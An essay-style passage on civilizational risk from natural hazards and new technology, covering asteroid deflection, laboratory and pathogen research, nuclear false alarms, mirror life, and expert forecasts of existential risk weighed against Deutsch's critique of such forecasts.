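Over 10,000 years, a supereruption is about 45 per cent likely, and several plagues on the scale of the Black Death would be likely at the historical rate. A civilization that stood still for that long should expect to be devastated at least once, though humanity would probably survive. Deutsch's "sooner or later" is therefore well supported if destruction means the ruin of a civilization and the period is thousands of years, but much less so if the period is a single century or destruction means the death of everyone.

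A civilization that kept innovating would face the same natural hazards, so standing still adds only the danger that new knowledge would have removed. How much it adds varies greatly by hazard. Willis and colleagues find no credible way to prevent a supereruption, so for the first few decades an inventive civilization might be almost as exposed to one as a stagnant civilization with the same food reserves. Innovation would help sooner against disease, where researchers already know much of what to look for.

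## Cases in which the same knowledge protects and endangers

Among the natural hazards that could devastate civilization, a large asteroid impact is the only one that people can predict decades ahead and may be able to prevent. The same knowledge could also help someone cause an impact. Medicine, nuclear physics and synthetic biology raise the same problem, and people have handled it much better in some of these fields than in others.

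### Finding and moving asteroids

In 1994 astronomers knew of about 100 asteroids at least a kilometre wide on orbits that cross the Earth's, and estimated that there were about 2,000. *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (Sagan and Ostro, 1994) described a plan to find more than 95 per cent of them within 30 years for $300 million. Automated surveys such as Catalina and Pan-STARRS have since done roughly that, although the population turned out to be only about half as large as estimated.

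An asteroid survey makes people safer without moving any asteroids. It gives people warning, because astronomers can usually predict the path of a well-tracked asteroid for about a century.

NASA has also tried moving an asteroid. On 26 September 2022 it crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, which is 151 metres wide and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. Neither was a threat to the Earth. Dimorphos had taken 11 hours 55 minutes to complete an orbit (Greenwood, 2026, *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission*), and the collision shortened this by 33 minutes (IT-Online, 2026, *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact*). NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum change for success. Much of the extra push came from rock that flew back off the surface and drove the asteroid the other way, as exhaust drives a rocket.

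The asteroid's speed still changed by only about 2.7 millimetres per second. A small change in speed adds up, because the asteroid reaches the Earth's orbit a little earlier or later each time round. By a rough calculation, a push of this size would displace an asteroid by about 2,500 kilometres after ten years, which is less than half the Earth's radius. Engineers would need more time, a heavier spacecraft or several impacts to turn a direct hit into a miss. An asteroid a kilometre wide would also be nearly 300 times as massive as Dimorphos if it were made of similar rock, so the same collision would hardly change its speed.

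In November 2026 the European Space Agency released the first close images of Dimorphos from its Hera spacecraft. According to IT-Online, scientists had debated whether the DART impact had left a crater, changed the asteroid's shape or done neither. One face is now flattened into a crater the size of a sports stadium, while the boulder fields elsewhere look unchanged. Dimorphos is also tumbling, and hundreds of boulders a few metres wide orbit the two asteroids. Hera has yet to measure the mass of Dimorphos, which researchers need to work out how efficient the impact was and to predict how other asteroids would respond. DART showed that deflection by impact works on one small asteroid, but an asteroid with a different structure might react quite differently.

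### The warning about 2024 YR4

The asteroid 2024 YR4 tested the warning system. A telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed the Earth. A month later, three centres independently calculated a chance of more than 1 per cent that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) explains that this triggered an existing rule, under which the International Asteroid Warning Network notifies the United Nations of any such risk from an object more than about 10 metres wide. The network sent the notice, its first, two days later. Because its members had agreed on the threshold beforehand, no agency had to decide during the scare whether to announce the danger.

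The estimated chance of an Earth impact rose to 3.1 per cent, the highest on record according to Live Science's *'City killer' asteroid will narrowly miss the moon, James Webb Telescope reveals*, and then fell to zero. Such estimates often rise before they fall, even though the asteroid's course doesn't change. Astronomers begin with a long band of positions where the asteroid might be. New observations shorten the band, and as long as the Earth remains inside it, the Earth takes up a growing share of it.

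The asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a 4.3 per cent chance of hitting the Moon when it became too faint for every telescope except the James Webb Space Telescope. Webb found it again in February 2026, and NASA then ruled out that impact too. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) gives its width as about 61 metres and reports that it cannot hit the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years. An asteroid of that size could destroy a city but would not threaten civilization.

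The system worked, but astronomers found 2024 YR4 only after it had passed the Earth. If it had been on course to hit that week, they might have given no warning. Rivkin and de Wit, who led the Webb observations, write that NASA is developing a space telescope, the Near-Earth Object Surveyor, to search for asteroids. It should find many that telescopes on the ground miss.

### The deflection dilemma

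Sagan and Ostro supported the surveys but opposed building the means to deflect asteroids before anyone had found a threat. People who can push an asteroid off a collision course with the Earth can also push a harmless one towards it. Sagan and Ostro accepted that aiming an asteroid is harder than turning one away, but not orders of magnitude harder. They calculated that nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could direct one known asteroid, 1991 OA, at the Earth in 2070. Among the 100 large asteroids then known, such an opportunity would arise roughly once a century. If nearly all 2,000 were catalogued, an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable one, change its orbit and send it into the Earth.

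They put the natural chance of an impact that would disrupt civilization at one in a few thousand per century. They argued that deflection technology would do more harm than good if it made a deliberate or accidental impact more likely than that. They thought the chance of misuse was unknown but probably much higher than the natural risk, and pointed out that Hitler and Stalin had both ruled industrial states in the twentieth century.

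They also considered a possible objection from Deutsch, that without deflection technology people will eventually be defenceless against a devastating impact. They replied that "eventually" most likely means within the next few hundred thousand years. A survey would usually give many decades of warning, so people could wait to develop the technology until they found a threatening asteroid, when doing so would probably be cheaper and safer. This reply applies the argument for relying on the ability to restart, but only to a single technology.

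Comets that fall in from far beyond the outermost planet may give only a few months' notice, which is too little time to prepare a defence. Sagan and Ostro thought comets might make up as much as a quarter of the serious impact hazard. They judged a defence against such comets unaffordable and too dangerous to build, and accepted the remaining risk.

*The Deflector Selector* (2018) objects to waiting on the grounds that a technology is useless if it takes longer to develop than the warning lasts. This objection is fairly weak for kilometre-wide asteroids, because astronomers have found nearly all of them, but much stronger for asteroids the size of 2024 YR4, most of which remain undiscovered. Treaties also prohibit nuclear tests in space, so engineers have never tried nuclear explosives on an asteroid, although they would probably work best on a large one.

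Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, argues in *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* that Sagan and others overstated the danger of misuse. A defender can push an asteroid anywhere except towards the Earth, while an attacker has to hit a small target. An asteroid would also take months or longer to arrive, so other countries could see it coming and push it away, and it would harm the attacker's own side. Any state able to use one would already have better weapons, and even people who wanted to kill everyone would have cheaper methods.

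The best of these replies is that cheaper methods exist, because it applies even to attackers who do not care about their own survival. Other countries could push the asteroid away again only if they had deflection technology of their own, so that reply is an argument for building some in advance. Founders Pledge also expects the danger to grow if people settle other planets, since attackers would no longer live on the world they were attacking.

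The success of the surveys has weakened the case for having large deflection systems ready. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate of 1 in 120,000 per century for the remaining chance that a kilometre-wide asteroid will hit Earth, far below the natural risk that Sagan and Ostro assumed. A system built only for such asteroids would do more harm than good if it added even a 1 in 100,000 chance of misuse. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord judges that a self-inflicted impact is extremely unlikely but may still be a bigger risk than a natural one. A spacecraft like DART could help against a small asteroid but is far too weak to turn a large one into a weapon. Governments can therefore develop small impactors now and leave large nuclear systems until they need them, which is a simple form of differential technological development.

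People could also cause an impact by accident. If an asteroid passes through a keyhole, a small region of space near the Earth, it will hit the planet on a later orbit. The asteroid Apophis will pass about 32,000 kilometres above the Earth's surface in April 2029, and several groups want to send spacecraft to study it. *Precautionary Planetary Defence* (2021) warns that a spacecraft that went out of control and struck such an asteroid could create a future emergency, and argues for strict limits on these missions even at some loss to science.

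A deflection that only partly succeeds could move an asteroid's point of impact from one country to another, a problem that *From impact refugees to deterritorialized states* (2021) calls the "Real Deflection Dilemma". The possible impact zone for asteroid 2024 YR4 ran from the eastern Pacific across South America and Africa to South Asia, so a failed attempt to save one city might have destroyed another. The international group that plans asteroid missions can only advise governments, and no treaty settles which governments may take such a risk on behalf of the rest.

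### Vaccines and laboratories

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before a worldwide vaccination campaign eliminated it. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977. The following year Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, died of smallpox. She worked in the same building as a laboratory that kept the virus for research. Investigators concluded that she had caught it from the laboratory, though they never established exactly how.

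COVID-19 vaccines show how quickly science can protect people. Britain became the first country to authorize a fully tested vaccine on 2 December 2020, 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years.

Researchers disagree widely about how many lives COVID-19 vaccines saved. In *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in 2022, Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated from a model that the first year of vaccination had prevented 14.4 million deaths, or 19.8 million if they included COVID-19 deaths missing from the official counts. In 2025 John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated only about 2.5 million for the whole period to 2024, largely because they assumed that infection was less deadly. Both estimates depend on what would have happened without vaccines, which nobody observed.

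Even the highest of these estimates is only about 0.25 per cent of the world's population, so the vaccines did not prevent civilizational devastation. But they showed that people can sometimes develop a defence against a new disease in less than a year. Distributing the vaccines in poor countries was harder. Watson and colleagues calculated that vaccination would have prevented 45 per cent more deaths in low-income countries if each had met the international target of vaccinating a fifth of its people by the end of 2021.

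Vaccine developers worked so quickly because they could read the virus's genetic sequence and make genetic material to order. The same abilities allow a laboratory to recreate or alter a dangerous virus. Even ordinary research on natural viruses carries some risk. After the 2003 SARS epidemic ended, the virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. The Beijing outbreak spread outside the laboratory and killed one person.

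A much larger outbreak may also have come from research. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, although a virus circulating naturally should have changed a great deal in twenty years. Many virologists concluded that it had escaped from a laboratory, but Michelle Rozo and Gigi Kwik Gronvall argued in 2015 that a vaccine trial was also a plausible source.

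Stuart Blacksell and colleagues searched the scientific literature from 2000 to 2021 and found 309 laboratory-acquired infections and 16 escapes of pathogens. The true numbers must be higher, since many accidents never appear in a journal. There is no worldwide register of laboratory accidents, so nobody can calculate a reliable rate. Investigators still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. An expert group advising the World Health Organization reported in 2025 that the available evidence favoured a natural origin, but the group could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information it had requested.

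International law has been weak protection against deliberate misuse. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans biological weapons but has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 a military facility in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

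Governments have also struggled to regulate research that makes a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. In 2011, two teams altered an influenza virus to spread more easily between mammals. A US advisory board recommended withholding the details, then reversed most of its advice within months. Influenza researchers voluntarily paused this kind of work for a year. The US government stopped funding some of it in 2014 and started again in 2017. In May 2025, the president suspended funding again by executive order and told officials to write another policy. These rules apply mainly to government-funded research, and other countries have their own.

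Defenders of experiments that make viruses more dangerous say the work reveals which natural viruses deserve most attention. Critics such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch say safer methods can provide much of the same information. The COVID-19 vaccines give the critics some support, because developing them did not require making any virus more dangerous. A civilization could probably give up the riskiest experiments and keep most of its ability to make vaccines. It would lose much of that ability if it also gave up synthesizing genetic sequences, which both the experiments and the vaccines depend on.

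### Bombs and warnings

Nuclear physics has also saved lives. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels. Some historians credit nuclear weapons with preventing a third world war, but this claim is much harder to test.

The Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954 was two and a half times as powerful as its planners expected because of the mistake about lithium. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands to the east, and the American military did not evacuate the people of Rongelap for about two days. The ash also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the official danger zone. All 23 of its crew became ill, and one died that September.

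The actual yield was nearly twice the highest figure in the scientists' range, which shows that experts can be badly wrong even when they state their uncertainty. *Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, applies this to very small risks. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake. The real risk then depends almost entirely on how likely the disaster is when the calculation is wrong.

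Los Alamos scientists faced this problem when they considered whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect this, but they recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. By then several bombs had already exploded. Physics had always made ignition impossible, so in one sense nobody was ever in danger. But the scientists had acted before they fully understood the question, and they were lucky that the answer was harmless.

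Nuclear false alarms involve a different kind of luck. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed many Soviet missiles on their way because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Missile crews went on alert and fighter aircraft took off, but within minutes officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Marshall Shulman, an adviser at the US State Department, wrote afterwards that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. A 1980 report by the senators Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart found 147 alarms in 18 months that officers had to evaluate as possible attacks.

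The officers followed their procedures and the independent sensors worked, although people often tell stories like this as proof that only luck prevented a war. The officers also had time to check, and there was no confrontation with the Soviet Union to make an attack seem more likely. The same error during the Cuban missile crisis might have ended differently. The risk of war depends on how likely a false alarm is to pass every check and lead to a launch, which nobody knows. At the rate of alarms that Goldwater and Hart reported, a 1 in 10,000 chance of launch per alarm would mean roughly a 1 per cent chance of war each year, while a 1 in a million chance would mean roughly 1 in 10,000.

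The absence of nuclear war since 1945 does little to narrow down the annual risk of one. If the risk were about 1 in 35 a year, there would still be a one-in-ten chance of going 81 years without a nuclear war. That rate is the upper bound given by the method Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used for natural extinction, and it would make nuclear war about 94 per cent likely within a century. The true risk may be far lower, but the record alone cannot rule out one that high. Not every nuclear war would reach the threshold of civilizational devastation.

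Governments have controlled nuclear weapons better than many people expected in the 1950s. Few states have them, and the world's stockpile has fallen by more than four-fifths since its peak, to about 12,000 warheads. But New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. The danger has lasted for eight decades, and preventing disaster still depends on people and machines working properly every day.

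### Mirror life

Mirror life does not exist yet, so it is a test of whether people can recognize a dangerous invention and give it up before anyone builds it. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Known life makes its proteins almost entirely from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms of these and other molecules.

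The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that mirror-image molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, because the body cannot easily break them down and the immune system does not react to them. The same properties might be disastrous in a mirror bacterium, which could reproduce. Immune systems recognize bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium until it was too late.

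In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They concluded that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans (Hunt, 2024, *Scientists warn of 'unprecedented' risks of research into mirror life*). Many of them had at first doubted that mirror bacteria were a serious danger, and according to The Straits Times, several had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term scientific goal. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

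The group recommended that nobody be allowed to pursue mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to support such work. It wanted research on mirror molecules to continue. The scientists thought the ability to create a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Creating one within a decade would take a coordinated effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, which cost billions of dollars.

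The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned in 2026 that mirror cells could have catastrophic consequences in some scenarios, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article from kz24.news. In July of that year, the research organization RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone in the world from creating mirror life. It argued that once a viable organism exists, it may be too late to regulate it in the usual way, by watching for harm and correcting mistakes. Specialists in synthetic biology, biosecurity and regulation met in Singapore that September to discuss the issue. None of these steps is a binding international ban.

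The danger is uncertain, because nobody has observed a mirror organism. According to kz24.news, British government advisers pointed out that a mirror structure might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. It would also find fewer usable nutrients. Scientists can't settle the question by making a mirror bacterium, since that is the experiment they want to prevent.

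Biologists have paused research before. In 1974 leading scientists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and most of their colleagues complied. After a conference at Asilomar in California the following year, they resumed the experiments under safety rules, and the outbreaks some people had feared did not happen. That pause was temporary and sacrificed little. The proposed restraint on mirror life is more demanding because it might have to last indefinitely, and scientists might never learn whether it had been necessary.

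So far, mirror life has been an unusually easy case. No government is known to want it as a weapon, no company depends on it, and researchers can pursue most of the medical benefits without making a living cell. Leo Szilard faced a much harder task in 1939, when he asked the French physicist Frédéric Joliot to stop publishing on nuclear chain reactions. Joliot had a discovery ready and rivals who might publish it first, and he refused. Mirror life will become more like Szilard's case if the work gets cheap enough for a small laboratory, because one group could then ignore a restriction that everyone else respected. The Straits Times reports that progress in synthetic biology and AI is already making this more likely, and calls for global rules and checks on orders of synthetic DNA and RNA before then.

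Regulators would also find it hard to draw a line between useful mirror chemistry and the steps that lead to a mirror cell. A limit too close to the finished organism would leave someone else only a short final step, while a limit too far back would forbid useful medicine. The scientists who gave the warning could see the problem only because immunologists, ecologists and synthetic biologists had learned enough to combine their knowledge. A civilization that had halted biology in 1950 could neither have recognized the danger nor created it.

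### Why survival so far is weak evidence

These cases are among the best documented, which makes them a poor sample for estimating how often discoveries endanger civilization. Historians remember dramatic near misses and tend to study technologies that became important, and they may overlook dangerous projects that people quietly abandoned. Nobody has a list of all the discoveries that might have been devastating, so the share that ended in disaster or a lucky escape is unknown.

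A successful warning also prevents the disaster that would have shown it was justified. Nielsen (2024) points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that a strong enough argument for an existential risk will probably make people act to avert it. If scientists never make mirror bacteria, for example, sceptics can always say the danger was imaginary.

Nielsen worries about what he calls "recipes for ruin", instructions that are simple and cheap to follow and would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. He says that nobody knows of one today, but he thinks people will probably discover some if research continues under present institutions, an opinion he does not argue for in detail. He also suspects that some recipes may be extremely difficult to defend against, whatever else people have invented. The only protection against those would be to avoid the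 research that leads to them.

Humanity's survival so far does little to rule out such discoveries, because most inventions could never have been black balls. Suppose there have been ten serious candidates, each with the same probability *p* of devastating civilization. The chance of surviving all ten is

$$(1-p)^{10}$$

The probability of ten safe outcomes in a row falls to one in ten when the risk per discovery, *p*, is about 21 per cent, so ten safe outcomes cannot rule out a one-in-five risk for the next such discovery. With twenty safe outcomes, the corresponding value of *p* would still be about 11 per cent. Survivorship bias makes the record even less informative about discoveries that would have killed everyone. The bias matters less for civilizational devastation, which most people would survive, so the absence of any such disaster since 1945 is evidence that the risk per discovery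 is not close to 100 per cent, but it does not show that the risk is low.

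## What expert forecasts say, and whether such forecasts mean anything

Humanity's past survival is weak evidence of how dangerous future discoveries will be, so any estimate of that danger has to rely on judgement. Toby Ord and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, have both produced estimates for human-made and natural risks, so the two can be compared.

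### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 6. Most of this risk came from AI that does not share human aims (1 in 10) and engineered pandemics (1 in 30). He put nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000, and all other natural risks combined at 1 in 10,000. On these figures, human-made risk is roughly 800 times as large as natural risk.

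The natural estimates are much better supported than the human-made ones. Ord argues in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) that humanity's long survival rules out a high natural risk. No comparable record supports his 1 in 10 estimate for AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that his numbers were neither precise nor completely objective and were meant to show the right order of magnitude. But even if he overstated human-made risk a hundredfold, it would still be about eight times the natural risk.

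### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast global risks. They were 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology, and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Participants made their own forecasts, then argued in teams and revised their answers over four stages.

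The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasters, and it could not reward anyone after human extinction. For the long-range questions, it therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. This encourages careful thought, but it measures knowledge of other people's opinions. According to Rose Hadshar and the institute, superforecasters scored higher than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters.

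The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population to below 5,000. The catastrophe threshold is close to Bostrom's 15 per cent, but its time limit excludes slower disasters. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, probably nothing in recorded history would qualify, since even the Black Death killed its victims over a longer period.

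The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. To compare human-made with natural risk, we can add up the median forecasts for individual dangers. In the table, human-made risk covers AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens in the tournament rows, and Ord's wider list in the first row.

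| Forecaster and outcome | Human-made | Natural | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe within 100 years | 17% | 0.02% | about 800 |
| Experts, extinction by 2100 | 4.6% | 0.015% | about 300 |
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.46% | 0.006% | about 75 |
| Experts, catastrophe by 2100 | 23% | 0.94% | about 24 |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe by 2100 | 6.9% | 1.05% | about 7 |

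These ratios are rough, because medians do not add up exactly and different experts answered different questions. The experts' figure for natural catastrophes other than disease comes from a blog post, Wash Park Prophet's *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023). The equivalent extinction figure in the table is the median for all participants, about 0.005 per cent. The organizers collected the pathogen forecasts in a separate survey because they feared that open discussion might produce dangerous information. Only seven biology experts answered the final round of that survey.

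### How far the forecasters agree

Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same estimate of natural catastrophe, about 1 per cent, but the experts' total for human-made catastrophe was more than three times the superforecasters'. According to Astral Codex Ten, this pattern held across the tournament. Both groups used clear past data where it existed and reached similar answers, but they disagreed about events that had never happened, such as global nuclear war.

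Both groups nevertheless ranked human-made risk above natural risk, as Ord did. Hadshar and the institute also say that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural extinction risk, but their own figures don't support this. Ord puts the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war, while the superforecasters put it at only about five times.

Superforecasters and biology experts also ranked the risks from disease in opposite orders. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that superforecasters gave a natural pathogen a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and an engineered one 0.8 per cent. The biology experts gave 0.85 per cent for a natural pathogen and 3 per cent for an engineered one. If AI and nuclear war were excluded, natural catastrophe would rank first in the superforecasters' forecasts.

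The medians also don't show how widely individual forecasts varied. Even excluding people who answered zero, the 95th-percentile forecast of natural extinction risk was more than 60,000 times the 5th-percentile forecast.

The ratio of human-made to natural risk does not measure how dangerous it would be to stop innovating. Nuclear war accounts for more than half of the superforecasters' human-made catastrophe risk, and the warheads would remain if invention stopped. AI and engineered pathogens, which a halt might do more to prevent, account for about 3 per cent in the superforecasters' estimates and 15 per cent in the experts'.

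The forecasters of natural risks also assumed that medicine would keep improving. According to Williams, several teams extrapolated from past epidemics and estimated a 20 to 24 per cent chance that a natural pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. Most participants then lowered this figure, usually because of modern medicine and other technology, and the final medians were about 4 per cent for superforecasters and 8 per cent for biology experts. If the superforecasters had not made this adjustment, and the risk of larger catastrophes scaled in the same way, their 1 per cent estimate for a larger catastrophe from natural disease would be about 6 per cent. The risk for a stagnant civilization would fall somewhere between these two figures, because it would keep today's medicine but gain no more.

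### What has happened since 2022

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its AI forecasts predate the recent boom. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's later check of the 38 questions that had been settled, found that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups overestimated progress in making hydrogen from renewable electricity and capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

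The experts did better on AI, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so the results give little reason to trust either group's forecast for 2100 over the other's. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but neither beat a simple rule that continued the current trend.

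It is unclear how much risk estimates should change in response to faster AI progress. The superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament had given a median tournament forecast of 0.225 per cent for extinction from AI by 2100. Their median rose to 1 per cent when the survey asked them to assume that AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6 to 15 per cent in the year after the tournament, according to Astral Codex Ten. But when the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, most kept their original forecasts. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said he thought that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but he did not publish a new table of estimates.

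Other doubts about the tournament concern who took part and how the questions were presented. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that takes existential risk unusually seriously, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. About half the experts also dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more worried than those who left. In a related survey, members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when the institute presented the question in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect tournament participants less, but nobody had tested this.

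Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

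### Deutsch's objection

Deutsch thinks such forecasts have a deeper problem than a lack of feedback. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he replies to the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote in *Our Final Century* (2003) that civilization had no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. Rees feared engineered diseases, laboratory accidents and other results of new knowledge. He argued that no single danger had to be likely for the total risk to be high, because progress keeps creating new ones, as in repeated games of Russian roulette.

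Deutsch replied that nothing a player thinks can change the odds in Russian roulette, whereas the future of civilization depends on what people think and do. We know the game's possible outcomes and their probabilities, but we cannot know those of civilization because people have not yet created the knowledge that will decide its future. Deutsch calls a claim to know such things "prophecy" and distinguishes it from a prediction that follows from a good explanation.

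In Walker's interview *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch gives the example of someone in 1900 trying to forecast the future of energy. Scientists had only recently discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew it could be a source of power. To predict nuclear power, the forecaster would have needed the knowledge that made it possible. Even a forecaster who somehow learned it was coming might have wrongly concluded that it would prevent global warming, because they could not have foreseen the anti-nuclear movement. Walker then asks whether estimates like Ord's should help us decide which existential risks to address, and Deutsch answers "absolutely not".

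The example shows that nobody can forecast the content of a discovery before making it. But people can sometimes forecast something about discoveries without knowing their content, as a drug company does when it estimates how many of its experimental drugs will reach the market. The company bases its estimate on hundreds of earlier drugs, and Deutsch would accept even that estimate only if people understood the process that determines how often drugs succeed. Nobody has a comparable sample of civilizations that invented advanced AI.

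The objection therefore applies more strongly to some of Ord's estimates than to others. He gives a 1 in 30 chance of catastrophe from unforeseen human-made risks, which is a very clear case of what Deutsch calls prophecy. The objection is weaker for nuclear war, which needs no new discovery, and forecasters can study false alarms, arsenals and past crises. Future diplomacy and defences will still affect its probability, so even that estimate is partly a guess about knowledge that does not exist yet.

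### Whether a decision needs a probability

A Bayesian, who represents uncertain beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives, can reply that governments have to decide anyway. Suppose a pause in some technology costs *C*, a catastrophe would cost *L*, and the chance of catastrophe is *p* if people proceed and *q* if they pause. Then the pause is worth its cost if

$$(p - q)L > C$$

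If the catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the pause, a government that weighs harms by their probability should pause if doing so would lower the risk of catastrophe by more than 1 in 1,000. A government that proceeds without estimating this reduction is still acting as if it were smaller than that, or as if pausing would raise the risk.

Deutsch tells Walker that he is not aware of any quarrel with Bayesian decision theory. He objects to treating a theory's probability as a measure of how well evidence supports it. He advises acting on the best available explanation, the one whose rivals have failed under criticism, and says it is irrational to base decisions on what merely might be true. This advice works when there is one good explanation, but it gives little help to a government facing an unlikely danger that would do great harm. The best explanation of how a house works may imply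 that it will be standing next year, but insuring it is still sensible.

The Bayesian reply has limits too. Walker points out that Leonard Savage, one of the founders of Bayesian decision theory, thought it suitable only for "small worlds", in which people can consider all the possibilities before they act. The future of technology does not meet that condition. Putting a guess about *p* into the formula also does not make it evidence. A government can instead try the full range of serious estimates and see whether its decision changes. If a measure is worthwhile even on the superforecasters' lower figures, the government does not need to settle whether the experts were right to be more worried. Matt Clancy's growth model uses tournament forecasts in a similar way.

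### Whether the objection cuts both ways

If nobody can predict future discoveries, we can't know that defences will arrive in time. Several of Deutsch's claims seem to depend on such a prediction. He tells Walker that only the rapid growth of knowledge will rescue civilization, that people who want to protect it have a natural advantage over those who want to destroy it, and that every white ball drawn from Bostrom's urn reduces the number of black ones.

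Deutsch would defend his claims as explanations. He argues that fundamental knowledge helps people against dangers they have not yet imagined, and that many more people can work on protection than on destruction. But Bostrom also offers explanations: destructive technology may become cheaper, a few people will always want to use it, and police cannot stop them all. Deutsch's distinction between prediction and prophecy does not favour either argument, so we have to judge the explanations themselves. The claim about white balls is doubtful, since some discoveries, such as genetic synthesis, both protect and endanger people.

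Deutsch adds that many civilizations have fallen for lack of knowledge, but none from creating too much scientific knowledge. By his own standard this record is weak evidence, because frequencies mislead unless people understand what produced them, and no earlier civilization could have engineered a virus. He cites the record only to answer people who argue from frequencies. Without it, his case for faster discovery depends on the claim that new knowledge will usually protect people more than it endangers them. His objection to Rees is a reason to doubt that anyone can know this in advance.

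### Why natural frequencies are different

Most of Deutsch's objection does not apply to estimates of how often natural disasters occur, because volcanoes and asteroids do not respond to what people discover. He accepts that astronomers can calculate the probability of an impact by an object from the asteroid belt, since they understand how such objects move, but says there is no way to estimate it for objects from the distant Oort cloud or from outside the solar system. That goes too far, because large objects leave craters wherever they come from. Geologists can use the craters to estimate a long-run rate for all large impacts, though not when the next will come.

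The survival-time bound covers natural threats that nobody has identified. Deutsch might object that it is a frequency without an explanation, but there is a general explanation. Natural processes such as eruptions and impacts have occurred throughout human history regardless of human knowledge, and most of their rates change very slowly. This explanation is less convincing for disease, because medicine, travel and farming affect how pathogens emerge and spread.

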